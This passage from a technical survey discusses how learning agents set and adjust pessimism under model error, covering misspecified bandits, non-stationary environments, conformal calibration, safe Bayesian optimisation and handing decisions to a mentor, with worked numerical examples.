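Slowing the update works here because the class contains a good predictor to which the standard posterior gives too little weight. It doesn't help if every model in the class gives the wrong value. In the two-rate example, setting η = 0.4 reduces the odds after 1,000 trials from more than 10²⁵ to 1 to about 15 billion to 1, so the agent is still almost certain of the wrong rate.

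### A richer model, or a warning that the model is wrong

Giving the agent more models to consider helps only if they include an alternative to the assumption that is wrong. It would help in the two-rate example, where a flat prior over all success rates would let the posterior settle on 0.6 and keep the agent's uncertainty accurate throughout. But when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of possible input variables from 50 to 100, standard Bayes took even longer to recover, because every added model still assumed constant noise. With a correct noise model, the extra variables made almost no difference.

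The agent can also check its favoured model against the data. With a success rate of 0.7, the expected number of successes in 1,000 trials is 700, with a standard deviation of about 14. The observed 600 is nearly seven standard deviations lower. An agent that detects this conflict could go back to Hoeffding's penalty, which doesn't depend on a list of possible success rates. Grünwald and van Ommen describe SafeBayes as loosely this kind of check, because it chooses a learning rate well below 1 only if the posterior fails to concentrate.

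Both replies work only if the mistake is detectable from the data. If a sensor always reads 0.05 too high, its readings alone don't reveal the error, so detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a second sensor. An error that every judge shares also requires outside evidence to detect.

### What a remainder costs in linear bandits

Linear bandits show how a remainder affects total reward. Suppose that every action's average reward is only within ε of some linear function of its d features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, gave an algorithm whose regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

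$$\sqrt{dT} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$$

leaving out logarithms. With 25 features and ε = 0.05, the average regret per round is then about 5/√T + 0.25, ignoring constants. The two terms are equal after 400 rounds. After 40,000, the first has fallen to 0.025, while the second is still 0.25.

The factor √d arises because the agent estimates untried actions from the ones it has tried, and the model's errors on the tried actions can add up. Avoiding this factor can take far more trials than accepting it. With a thousand features, some problems require at least 18 trillion trials on average to find an action within 2ε of the best, even if the rewards contain no noise. About 7,750 trials are always enough to find one within 92ε.

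Earlier algorithms needed to know the model's error, ε, to explore more cautiously when the model was poor. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*. Their method runs several copies of a base algorithm, each suited to a different level of error, and uses the rewards to learn which to rely on. Its regret is of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithms, which is optimal for the problem they study. Their ε is an average over the rounds, so a few badly modelled situations do limited harm. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends guarantees for unknown ε to situations that depend on the ones before them.

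This method limits regret but doesn't measure ε, so an agent that needs a valid lower bound must get a limit on ε from another source. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies an agent that must certify which actions are nearly optimal. If the agent knows that the error is at most L, it can permanently widen its confidence radius by L√d. Without such a limit, according to the paper, knowing that rewards are roughly linear is no better than knowing nothing about their structure.

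How much regret a remainder adds also depends on the objective. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) considers an agent that is penalized for departing from a reference policy. A remainder of size ζ then adds a term of order Tζ² to the regret over T rounds. For T = 10,000 and ζ = 0.05, Tζ² is 25, while Tζ is 500. However, the agent must know ζ, and the policy it aims for is closer to the reference policy than the best policy is.

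### Remainders that do no harm

A model error that more data cannot remove does no harm if it never changes which action looks best. In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) found a threshold for this error of about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap in expected reward between the best action and any other, and d is the number of features. Their algorithm's regret has the same bound as with a correct model, up to logarithmic factors, if the error is below this threshold, but efficient learning is impossible if the error is above it. With 25 features and a gap of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.1.

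The remaining error may also be smaller for actions close to the best one. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the error for each action is at most a fraction ρ of that action's shortfall from the best one. With ρ = 0.1, the model may be wrong by up to 0.08 about an action that falls short by 0.8, but only by up to 0.005 about one that falls short by 0.05. If ρ is small enough, regret grows only as √T, with no permanent term. The assumption is strong, since the model must be exactly right about the best action. The paper also describes an earlier algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues that tests whether rewards are linear and switches to an ordinary bandit algorithm if they aren't.

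When the error that remains can change the ranking, too small an allowance for it may be disastrous. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) gives an example with four arms worth 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35. The agent has old data about each arm and assumes that no arm is worth more than its average in that data plus 0.05.

| Old average of the best arm | Assumed maximum | Result |
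|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Regret grows logarithmically |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | Still logarithmic, but larger in theory |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | Regret grows linearly |

In the last case, the assumed maximum is below the second arm's true value of 0.5, so the agent picks that arm almost every round and loses 0.1 each time. An allowance slightly above 0.1 would have kept the regret logarithmic.

### An uncertainty set that stops shrinking

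The same kind of floor appears in robust planning. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021) studies a system whose state changes at each step according to known linear equations plus random disturbances. The planner has to estimate the distribution of the state at a given time from N independent runs of the system. Its measurements are partial and noisy, so it also has to estimate the state in each run.

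The radius of the Wasserstein set around the estimated states has two parts. The first accounts for having only N runs. As in Ramani's analysis, it falls to zero as N grows, though slowly in high dimensions. The second accounts for errors in the estimated states, and it falls only to a positive level that depends on the disturbances, the measurement noise and the uncertainty about the starting state.

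More runs can't remove this second part of the error because the planner needs the whole distribution, not just its average. Suppose a drone always finishes at the same spot, but each position estimate is off by one metre, to the left or right with equal chance. The average of 10,000 estimates is very accurate, but the estimated distribution still has half the flights ending a metre to the left and half a metre to the right. Better sensors would reduce this error. If the measurements reveal too little about the state, the error may even grow as the runs get longer.

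### Forgetting old data

If the environment keeps changing, the remainder grows as the data get older, so the agent can reduce it by dropping old observations. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two ways to do this. A sliding window uses only the last w steps. Discounting keeps everything but multiplies the weight of each observation by γ, a number below 1, at every step. The visit count of action i becomes

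$$N_t(i)=\sum_{s\le t}\gamma^{\,t-s}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the agent took action } i \text{ at step } s]$$

With γ = 0.99, this count cannot exceed 100, so the penalty stops falling even for an action the agent always takes. If the agent then neglects the action for 500 steps, the count drops below 1 and the penalty becomes about 12 times as large. As before, a growing penalty makes a pessimistic agent even less likely to return to the action, so with forgetting alone, the agent won't discover that a neglected action has improved.

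The best window balances sampling error against drift. Suppose an action's value changes by at most v per step and the agent takes the action at every step. The observations in a window of w steps are on average about w/2 steps old, so their average can be out of date by up to vw/2. Adding this to the sampling penalty gives

$$\frac{z\sigma}{\sqrt{w}}+\frac{vw}{2}$$

where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and the penalty at that window:

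$$w^{*}=\left(\frac{z\sigma}{v}\right)^{2/3},\qquad \text{penalty}=\frac{3}{2}\,(z\sigma)^{2/3}\,v^{1/3}$$

Neither formula contains the total amount of experience, so the penalty levels off once the agent has filled its window. Two-thirds of the penalty then covers sampling error, and one-third covers drift. The table uses σ = 0.5 again.

| Drift per step | Best window | Lasting penalty |
|---|---|---|
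| 0.001 | 88 | 0.132 |
| 0.0001 | 407 | 0.061 |
| 0.00001 | 1,890 | 0.028 |

At a drift of 0.0001, an agent that kept all its data for 10,000 steps could be wrong by 0.5, while its sampling penalty would be only 0.008. Actions that the agent rarely takes need longer windows and larger penalties. If it takes an action on one step in a hundred, the window and the penalty are both 4.6 times as large.

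For sudden changes, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) gives a different formula for the window, which depends on the number of changes. For 10,000 rounds with four changes and rewards between 0 and 1, the window is about 300 rounds. The designer would rarely know the number of changes in advance.

### How old evidence can trap an agent

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows how badly an agent can do if it keeps all its old data. For example, an optimistic agent might plan for 10,000 rounds with two arms that both pay nothing for the first 1,000. It tries each arm 500 times, and both upper bounds fall to about 0.192. Then the first arm starts to pay 1 and the second 0.192. If the agent tries the second arm first after the change, that arm's upper bound rises slightly above the other's and stays above it. The agent never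 tries the first arm again and loses about 0.81 in each of the last 9,000 rounds.

A sliding window limits this damage, but Mendelson and Tadmor proved that for any choice of window, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), even if there is at most one change. With a short window, the agent keeps forgetting which arm is better and has to retry inferior ones, while a long window can keep it on the wrong arm after a change for a time proportional to the window's length. Other algorithms achieve about √T on the same problems. Making the run 100 times as long multiplies regret by about 22 at the first rate and 10 at the second, ignoring logarithms.

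### Detecting a change and restoring caution

The agent can instead keep all its data until a test suggests that the environment has changed, then discard the data and start again with a large penalty. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines a change detector, an ordinary bandit algorithm and a schedule of forced exploration. The method does not require knowing how often the environment changes, and it outperformed earlier methods in tests across nine bandit settings.

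Forced exploration matters because a detector can't register a change in an action that the agent never tries. Garivier and Moulines proved that if an algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes, its regret with sudden changes must be at least of the order of T/ln T. Such an algorithm tries inferior actions so rarely that it can miss an improvement in one of them for most of the run.

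Small changes are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose the agent knows an action's old average precisely and compares it with a new batch of rewards, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 95 per cent chance of detection, it needs 11 new rewards to detect a fall of 0.5, but about 1,080 to detect a fall of 0.05. While collecting them, it loses about 5.5 in total reward from the larger fall and 54 from the smaller one.

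*How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) found a similar pattern in visual planning, where an agent chooses actions using a fixed, pre-trained model of its environment. The method checks for prediction errors in the directions to which the model is most sensitive and, when it raises an alarm, corrects the agent's behaviour. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the delay before an alarm closely followed the one predicted from the accumulated evidence. For the weakest changes, a simpler test based on the overall size of the errors did little better than chance.

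Caution can also return gradually. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) predicts AI agents' scores with intervals that widen when a score falls outside them. Around a release of the coding agent Windsurf, the intervals widened by 35 per cent within six hours, then narrowed again over 48 hours. Fixed-width intervals contained fewer scores after the release. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8 per cent wider than those of a standard method.

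### Choosing between a floor, forgetting and a reset

| Policy | Penalty in the long run | What the designer must choose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent floor | Falls to the floor | A limit on the remainder | Missed actions whose advantage is smaller than the floor |
| Forgetting | Levels off | A window or discount that suits the rate of change | Repeated learning, even if nothing changes |
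| Detection and reset | Falls until an alarm, then jumps | A false-alarm rate and an amount of exploration | Delays, exploration and unnecessary resets |

If the environment never changes and there is no bias, detection gives the smallest penalty in the running example. After 10,000 trials the penalty is 0.008, compared with 0.058 for a floor of 0.05 and 0.061 for a window chosen for a drift of 0.0001. A false alarm removes this advantage for a long time, since the penalty is still 0.082 after 100 new trials. If the agent responds to an alarm by refusing to act, it may also stop doing anything useful. *Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues that such inaction has hindered the use of learned controllers in physical systems.

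Forgetting old data works better when drift is steady, since each small change may be too weak to trigger an alarm. Detection is better suited to rare, large changes, because the agent can use all the data it collects between them. An agent that relies on detection still needs a small floor on its pessimism to cover changes too slight to detect. With either method, the agent also needs a floor for any bias present from the start, because recent data contain it as much as old data do and there is no change to detect.

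## Checking the schedule against observed errors

A floor, a window, a false-alarm rate and the rate at which a penalty falls are all guesses about how wrong the agent's estimates are. The designer can test them by having the agent record its lower bound and the number of trials behind it before each action, and the outcome afterwards. The designer then groups the records by number of trials and counts how often the bounds in each group failed.

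The check has to compare each bound with the quantity it describes. An action that succeeds 60 per cent of the time gives a reward of 0 in the other 40 per cent of trials, which is below any positive lower bound on its average reward, even a correct one. The designer therefore needs either a fresh batch of trials large enough to estimate the average or a bound on the next single outcome. A bound on a single outcome has to allow for chance as well as ignorance, so its penalty doesn't shrink to zero in a random environment.

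Failure rates at different levels of experience show whether a penalty is falling at the right speed. The table compares three schedules that agree at 25 trials, where each gives a 95 per cent bound. The estimates have normally distributed errors that shrink as 1/√n.

| Trials | Penalty falls as 1/√n | Penalty falls as 1/n | Penalty stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 0.002% | 26% |
| 25 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
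| 100 | 5% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 400 | 5% | 34% | almost never |

If the failure rate rises with experience, the penalty is falling too fast, and if the rate drops, the penalty is falling too slowly. With 400 independent checks at each level, a correct bound should fail about 20 times, give or take 4, so the 84 or so failures of the 1/n schedule at 100 trials would be obvious. With only 20 checks, even a correct bound has a 7.5 per cent chance of failing three times or more. (A designer who recalculates the rate after every check also needs a confidence sequence.)

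### What an overall rate can hide

Suppose 95 per cent of the checks come from familiar situations, where the bound fails 3 per cent of the time, and the rest come from rare situations, where it fails 43 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is 5 per cent, as intended. Among 1,000 checks, the bound would fail in about 21 of the 50 from rare situations, which the designer could easily see by counting those checks separately. But if those 50 checks come from 50 different situations, the designer can't tell which situations have bad bounds.

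The test should also cover the bounds the agent acted on, because an agent that picks the action with the highest bound tends to choose actions whose bounds are too high. In the earlier reactor experiment, both models passed a test on logged actions, although one needed a much larger multiplier to control the reactor safely.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A designer can also adjust each bound according to whether the previous one held. Ordinary conformal inference collects forecast errors on data that the model wasn't trained on and uses, for example, their 90th percentile as the allowance for the next error. The next error then falls within the allowance about 90 per cent of the time if the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A changing environment breaks this condition.

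Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the condition by adjusting the percentile after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

The target failure rate is α, and err_t is 1 if the bound failed at step t and 0 if it held. The allowance at step t is the 1 − α_t quantile of past errors. γ is a step size, not the discount factor. A failure lowers α_t, which makes the next allowance larger.

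For a lower bound, the relevant error is how far the outcome falls below the estimate. Suppose these errors have been normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one, the target is 10 per cent, and γ is 0.05.

| Step | α_t | Penalty | Bound | Next α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.28 | holds | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.25 | fails | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.55 | fails | 0.015 |
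| 4 | 0.015 | 2.17 | holds | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 2.05 | holds | 0.025 |

A failure lowers α_t nine times as much as a success raises it, so the changes cancel out when one bound in ten fails. If the bound had also failed at step 4, α_t would have dropped to −0.03. The method would then have used an infinite penalty, so the next bound couldn't have failed.

This keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ, and the guarantee follows by adding up the updates. Over T steps, γ times the sum of α − err_t equals the total change in α_t, which is limited. The observed failure rate therefore differs from α by at most

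$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds however the environment behaves. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used and a 10 per cent target, the limit is about 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 lowers the limit to 1.9 points after 1,000 steps but makes the penalty swing more from step to step.

The guarantee covers the average over time, not any particular step. A method that gave an infinite penalty nine times out of ten and no useful bound the tenth time would also have the right average. Gibbs and Candès therefore also checked shorter periods, using daily forecasts of stock volatility and a moving window of 500 trading days. Their method stayed close to the 90 per cent target on all 12 stocks, while a version with a fixed percentile strayed far from it on several, including Fannie Mae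 during the 2008 financial crisis. This check can still miss short runs of failures, because a crisis that caused 25 in a row would lower the success rate in such a window by only five points.

A few failures may raise a pessimistic agent's penalty enough to make it switch to a fallback, and it then gets no outcomes that could lower the penalty again. If every action shares one α_t, failures at high visit counts can also cancel out excess caution at low ones. The designer could keep a separate α_t for each range of counts, but each range would need thousands of outcomes for the guarantee to mean much.

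### One value function for every confidence level

Another approach prepares many levels of caution in advance and lets observations decide between them. In *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kumar and Levine train a single network that takes the failure probability δ as an input. Its output Q(s, a, δ) is meant to be the largest number that lies at or below the action's true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For an action with n(s, a) records, the network learns from the target

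$$\max_{\delta_1,\delta_2\le\delta}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',\delta_2)-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_1)}{n(s,a)}}\right]$$

where γ is again the discount factor and α sets the size of the penalty. A larger δ gives a smaller penalty, so the maximum is at δ₁ = δ₂ = δ if the stored values are in the right order. The penalty at δ = 0.5 is 39 per cent of the penalty at δ = 0.01, whatever the count, so δ works like the multiplier c.

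Hong and colleagues found that neural networks could estimate how often a state appeared in the data, but could not reliably distinguish tried actions from untried ones in the same state. They therefore multiply CQL's penalty by √(ln(1/δ)/n(s)), where n(s) is the estimated count for the state. The penalty then shrinks at a 1/√n rate, which it does not do in ordinary CQL. The lower-bound guarantee covers the value of the best action in each state, but not of every action. The proofs apply only when the agent keeps a separate value for each state and action.

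While acting, the agent keeps a belief over a set of confidence levels. It scores each level by how well its values agree with the observed rewards and next states:

$$\text{weight}(\delta)\propto\exp\left(-\sum\left(Q(s,a,\delta)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a',\delta)\right)^2\right)$$

The sum runs over everything the agent has observed since deployment. The printed formula omits the exponential and the minus sign, so it would favour the levels that predict worst. The example here includes both, because Hong and colleagues describe the sum as a stand-in for a log-likelihood. If three levels have total squared errors of 4, 2 and 1, their weights are about 4, 26 and 71 per cent. The agent draws a level according to these weights and takes the action with the highest value at that level.

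This rule compares the penalty with the agent's actual errors. In the count-based version, the stored value is the estimate from the data minus the penalty. If real outcomes fall short of the estimates by 0.1 on average, the δ whose penalty is about 0.1 fits best, and if they don't fall short at all, the δ with the smallest penalty fits best. But a penalty that matches the average error is too small about half the time, and a lower bound has to cover nearly all errors. The chosen δ is therefore useful for setting how cautious the agent is, but it no longer gives the probability that the bound is wrong.

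Hong and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid with lava. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time in the 2,500 training records, but only 15 per cent of the time during testing. CQL with a strong penalty kept to a long, safe route, while the new method became less cautious over ten test runs and took the shorter one. The grid had become safer, so this test doesn't show whether the method would become more cautious quickly enough if the grid had become more dangerous.

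They then trained agents on recorded play from 17 Atari games. Two datasets were random samples of 1 and 5 per cent of another agent's training history, and the third was the first 10 per cent of that history, which contains weaker play. The scores are averages of the middle half of the results, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a standard agent that learned online scores 100.

| Method | 1% sample | 5% sample | First 10% |
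|---|---|---|---|
| REM, an ensemble method | 16.5 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| CQL | 56.9 | 105.7 | 65.8 |
| Ensemble with adaptive choice of member | 15.2 | 57.2 | 75.3 |
| New method, fixed δ | 56.2 | 105.9 | 64.7 |
| New method, adaptive δ | 59.1 | 110.1 | 77.8 |

The adaptive version scored highest on every dataset, but its lead over the next best method was small. On the 1 per cent sample, its 95 per cent confidence interval of 51.8 to 65.6 contains all of CQL's interval. The clearest gain over CQL was on the data from weaker play. The version with a fixed δ did about as well as CQL throughout, so the improvement came from changing δ during play. Switching between ensemble members didn't have the same effect, probably because the members were all about equally cautious.

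For online fine-tuning, the method also learns upper bounds. It rules out actions whose lower bound is too far below the highest lower bound, then picks the remaining action with the highest upper bound. After 625,000 further training steps, it had the best score on four of five games. On Asterix, its score rose from 25.9 to 159.5, while CQL's rose from 18.6 to 52.7.

Later work has changed both the options the agent chooses between and the evidence it uses to choose. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* selects whole policies by the rewards they earn, which avoids relying on a value function's self-consistency. Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should produce policies that remember recent events, so that they can correct early mistakes, and point out that such policies can still avoid risk.

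*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies caution from state to state. The method divides the disagreement between value networks by a high percentile of their prediction errors on held-out records, and is more cautious where the result is larger. It averaged 85.2 on nine simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on, which uses the same caution everywhere. Without the division, the score on one hopping task fell from 59.3 to 16.1 in a single training run. The main results give 101.6 for the same task, so part of the drop may come from unstable training.

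The division puts different tasks on a common scale, but it doesn't correct the penalty for observed errors. Larger held-out errors make the agent less cautious for the same disagreement. Upadhyay also notes that the conformal guarantee holds only at calibration, because the networks keep changing afterwards.

### Learning a radius from forecast errors

In robust planning, the equivalent step is to adjust the radius of the uncertainty set. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a network to predict a suitable radius from current conditions. For a portfolio of 20 American stocks, one network forecasts several possible returns for the next day, a second sets the radius ρ of a Wasserstein set around that forecast, and the planner chooses the portfolio that does best in the worst case.

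After each day, the method measures the distance e between the forecast and the actual returns, scaled by their usual variation. The calibration loss is

$$\left(\tau-\mathbf{1}[e\le\rho]\right)(e-\rho)$$

with τ = 0.9. If the error exceeds the radius, the loss is 0.9 for each unit of the gap, and if the radius exceeds the error, it is 0.1 per unit. The average loss is lowest when the radius covers 90 per cent of errors, so this term stops the radius from collapsing. A second term adds a cost proportional to the radius, to stop it from inflating, and a third penalises large changes from one day to the next. The full objective also includes the accuracy of the forecast and the result of the investment decision.

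The size term reduces coverage. If its weight is a tenth of the calibration term's, the two terms balance at a radius that covers 80 per cent of errors instead of 90. A designer who needs a specific level of coverage would have to raise τ to compensate.

Over 515 test days, the learned radius covered only 75.5 per cent of errors, so errors fell outside it about two and a half times as often as intended. Coverage was still 75.3 per cent without the size term, which Guo partly blames for the shortfall, and training the networks without the investment objective didn't raise it. More likely, the test period differed from the training period, or the choice of model favoured investment results over coverage.

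Removing the calibration loss cut the average radius from 24.3 to 1 and coverage to zero, and the annual return went from a 26 per cent gain to an 11 per cent loss. Removing the size term changed almost nothing, probably because the calibration loss already penalises a radius that is too large. A fixed radius of 35.4 returned 27.5 per cent a year, slightly more than the learned one, so the evidence for adapting the radius is modest. It also comes from a single test period.

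The method fits the radius to errors, so a designer who kept retraining it on fresh errors would not need to assume a rate such as 1/√n. However, the coverage figure refers to single days' returns, so it doesn't show how often the set contained the true distribution, which can't be determined from a single day's return. Guo suggests a conformal correction where strict coverage matters.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

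A wrong bound does more harm when the agent may act only where its bounds indicate safety, as in safe Bayesian optimisation. For example, an engineer might want to find the best settings for a robot's controller without trying any that make the robot crash. The unknown function f(x) gives the performance of setting x, and every setting the agent tries must score at least h.

SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this, starts from a few settings known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process to its results. The lower bound at each setting is again the estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation, μ − βσ. SafeOpt assumes that performance changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings, so it treats a new setting as safe if the lower bound at a nearby safe setting, minus L times the distance between them, is at least h. It next tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that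 might be the best or might extend the safe region.

Everything depends on the multiplier β. A valid choice, when the model's noise variance λ is at most 1, is

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\frac{K_t}{\lambda}\right)+2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where B is a limit on the function's norm (a measure of its size and roughness), R measures the noise, and the matrix K_t records how similar the settings tried so far are to one another. The multiplier rises as the agent tries more settings, while σ falls.

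Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a hand-set multiplier, usually 2, 3 or 4, instead of a valid bound. According to *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021), this was because the older valid bounds were too cautious to be useful, but a hand-set multiplier removes the guarantee that a valid bound provides.

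To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10, for which a valid multiplier is always above 10. They first gave the model 100 noisy observations and checked whether the whole function stayed within two standard deviations of the estimate. On average, the function left that range somewhere in 27 per cent of datasets. This rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the bounds almost always held for some functions and almost always failed for others.

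SafeOpt then ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. The valid multiplier allowed a failure probability of 1 per cent. The last column gives the chosen setting's performance as a share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold.

| Method | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
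| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

The second row shows why an overall rate isn't enough. Its overall rate of 0.86 per cent meets the 1 per cent target, but on one function more than one run in eight was unsafe. An engineer has only one robot, and its function could be that one.

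The valid formula was safe when B was correct, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing high is safe but often leaves the agent unable to explore. Their proposed repair, LoSBO, therefore doesn't use the Gaussian process to judge safety. If a trial at x_t gives the measurement y_t, and the noise is never larger than E, the agent may also try any setting x for which

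$$y_t-E-L\,d(x_t,x)\ge h$$

where d is the distance between the settings. The true performance at x_t is at least y_t − E, and it can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, so every such setting is safe with certainty if E and L are right. With a measurement of 5, E = 0.5, L = 2 and a threshold of 3, the agent may move up to 0.75 units away.

The Gaussian process still guides the search, so the designer can tune β without affecting safety. The allowance for error doesn't shrink with the number of trials, and the safe region grows only when the agent finds settings that score well enough. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the method to several safety limits at once.

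The repair replaces one assumption with another that engineers can check more easily. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. In their experiments they could calculate L from the function itself, which a real user can't do. Estimating it by experiment requires trials that must already be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also cautions that L is not trivial to determine, and accepts that hand-set multipliers can produce usefully cautious behaviour. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports that these multipliers remain common but weaken the guarantees in practice.

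### What a record without failures can prove

Counting failures works well for bounds that should fail 5 per cent of the time, but it is much less useful for catastrophes that should almost never happen. Suppose each trial independently has a probability p of catastrophe. The chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that n clean trials leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

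$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

LoSBO had no unsafe runs in 10,000 on each of 100 functions, so its failure rate on any one of them could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Pooling the results gives a million safe runs, but the sample size for estimating how many similar functions would have unsafe runs is only 100, so that share could be as high as 3 per cent.

To show that a catastrophe happens less than once in a million trials, the agent needs about three million trials without one. If each trial takes ten minutes, one robot would need 57 years of continuous testing, and a hundred robots would need about seven months. One catastrophe during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. Even an agent ten times safer than required, with a true rate of one in ten million, has a 26 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in three million trials.

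The calculation also assumes that the agent and its environment stay the same. A pessimism schedule changes the agent, because each reduction in the penalty allows actions the agent would previously have avoided. Three million trials without a failure under a large penalty therefore don't establish the failure rate under a smaller one. The count restarts at zero after each reduction unless the designer has a separate argument that the new actions are equally safe.

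## Handing decisions over from a mentor as uncertainty falls

If a single failure is unacceptable, a designer can't find out by trial and error whether an agent is safe. Pure pessimism makes this worse because, as in the earlier two-action example, the agent avoids the actions whose results would justify less caution. Forcing it to explore would help in an ordinary bandit, but in other settings some actions do permanent damage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. No pessimism schedule solves this problem, because the agent needs to know which action is good before it tries either.

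A pessimistic agent can learn about actions it would not risk itself if a mentor can act in its place. The mentor may be a person or a program already known to be safe. When the mentor acts, the agent observes the choice and its result. The agent then needs a rule for when to ask the mentor to act.

### Cohen and Hutter's agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent of this kind. It considers a countable list of world-models, each of which gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history and action. It also has a list of policies that the mentor might be following. It starts with a prior over each list and repeats these steps:

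1. Update both posteriors by Bayes' rule. The mentor's policy can be learned only from steps on which the mentor acted.
2. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β, such as 0.95.
3. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value among these top models, and call that value Y.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor policy at random from the posteriors. Let X be the value of that policy in that world.
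5. Draw a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise follow the policy from step 3.

In symbols, step 3 is

$$Y=\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu\in M^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where M^β is the set of top models and V is the discounted value of policy π in world ν, scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. Each top model describes a whole environment, so the worst case is a single consistent world. A rectangular robust planner, by contrast, can combine the worst parts of many.

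The agent asks the mentor more often when the mentor might earn much more reward than the agent pessimistically expects to earn itself. Because the threshold Z can be arbitrarily small, even a slight possible advantage sometimes leads to a request.

### Three world-models before and after an observation

Suppose a machine has a familiar setting that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a new setting the agent has never used. A good run on the new setting earns 0.9 and a poor run earns 0.3, while a breakdown means zero reward forever. The agent considers three world-models and sets β at 0.95.

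| World-model | Good run | Poor run | Breakdown | Value of new setting | Weight before | Weight after one good run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 90% | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

At first, models 1 and 2 have a combined weight of only 0.90, so the top set must include model 3. The worst case for the new setting is then about zero, so the agent prefers the familiar one, with Y = 0.5.

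If the agent is sure that the mentor would use the new setting, X is 0.84 when it draws model 1 and 0.60 when it draws model 2. With Z uniform between 0 and 2, the chance of a request is 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 12 per cent per step, so the first request comes after eight or nine steps on average.

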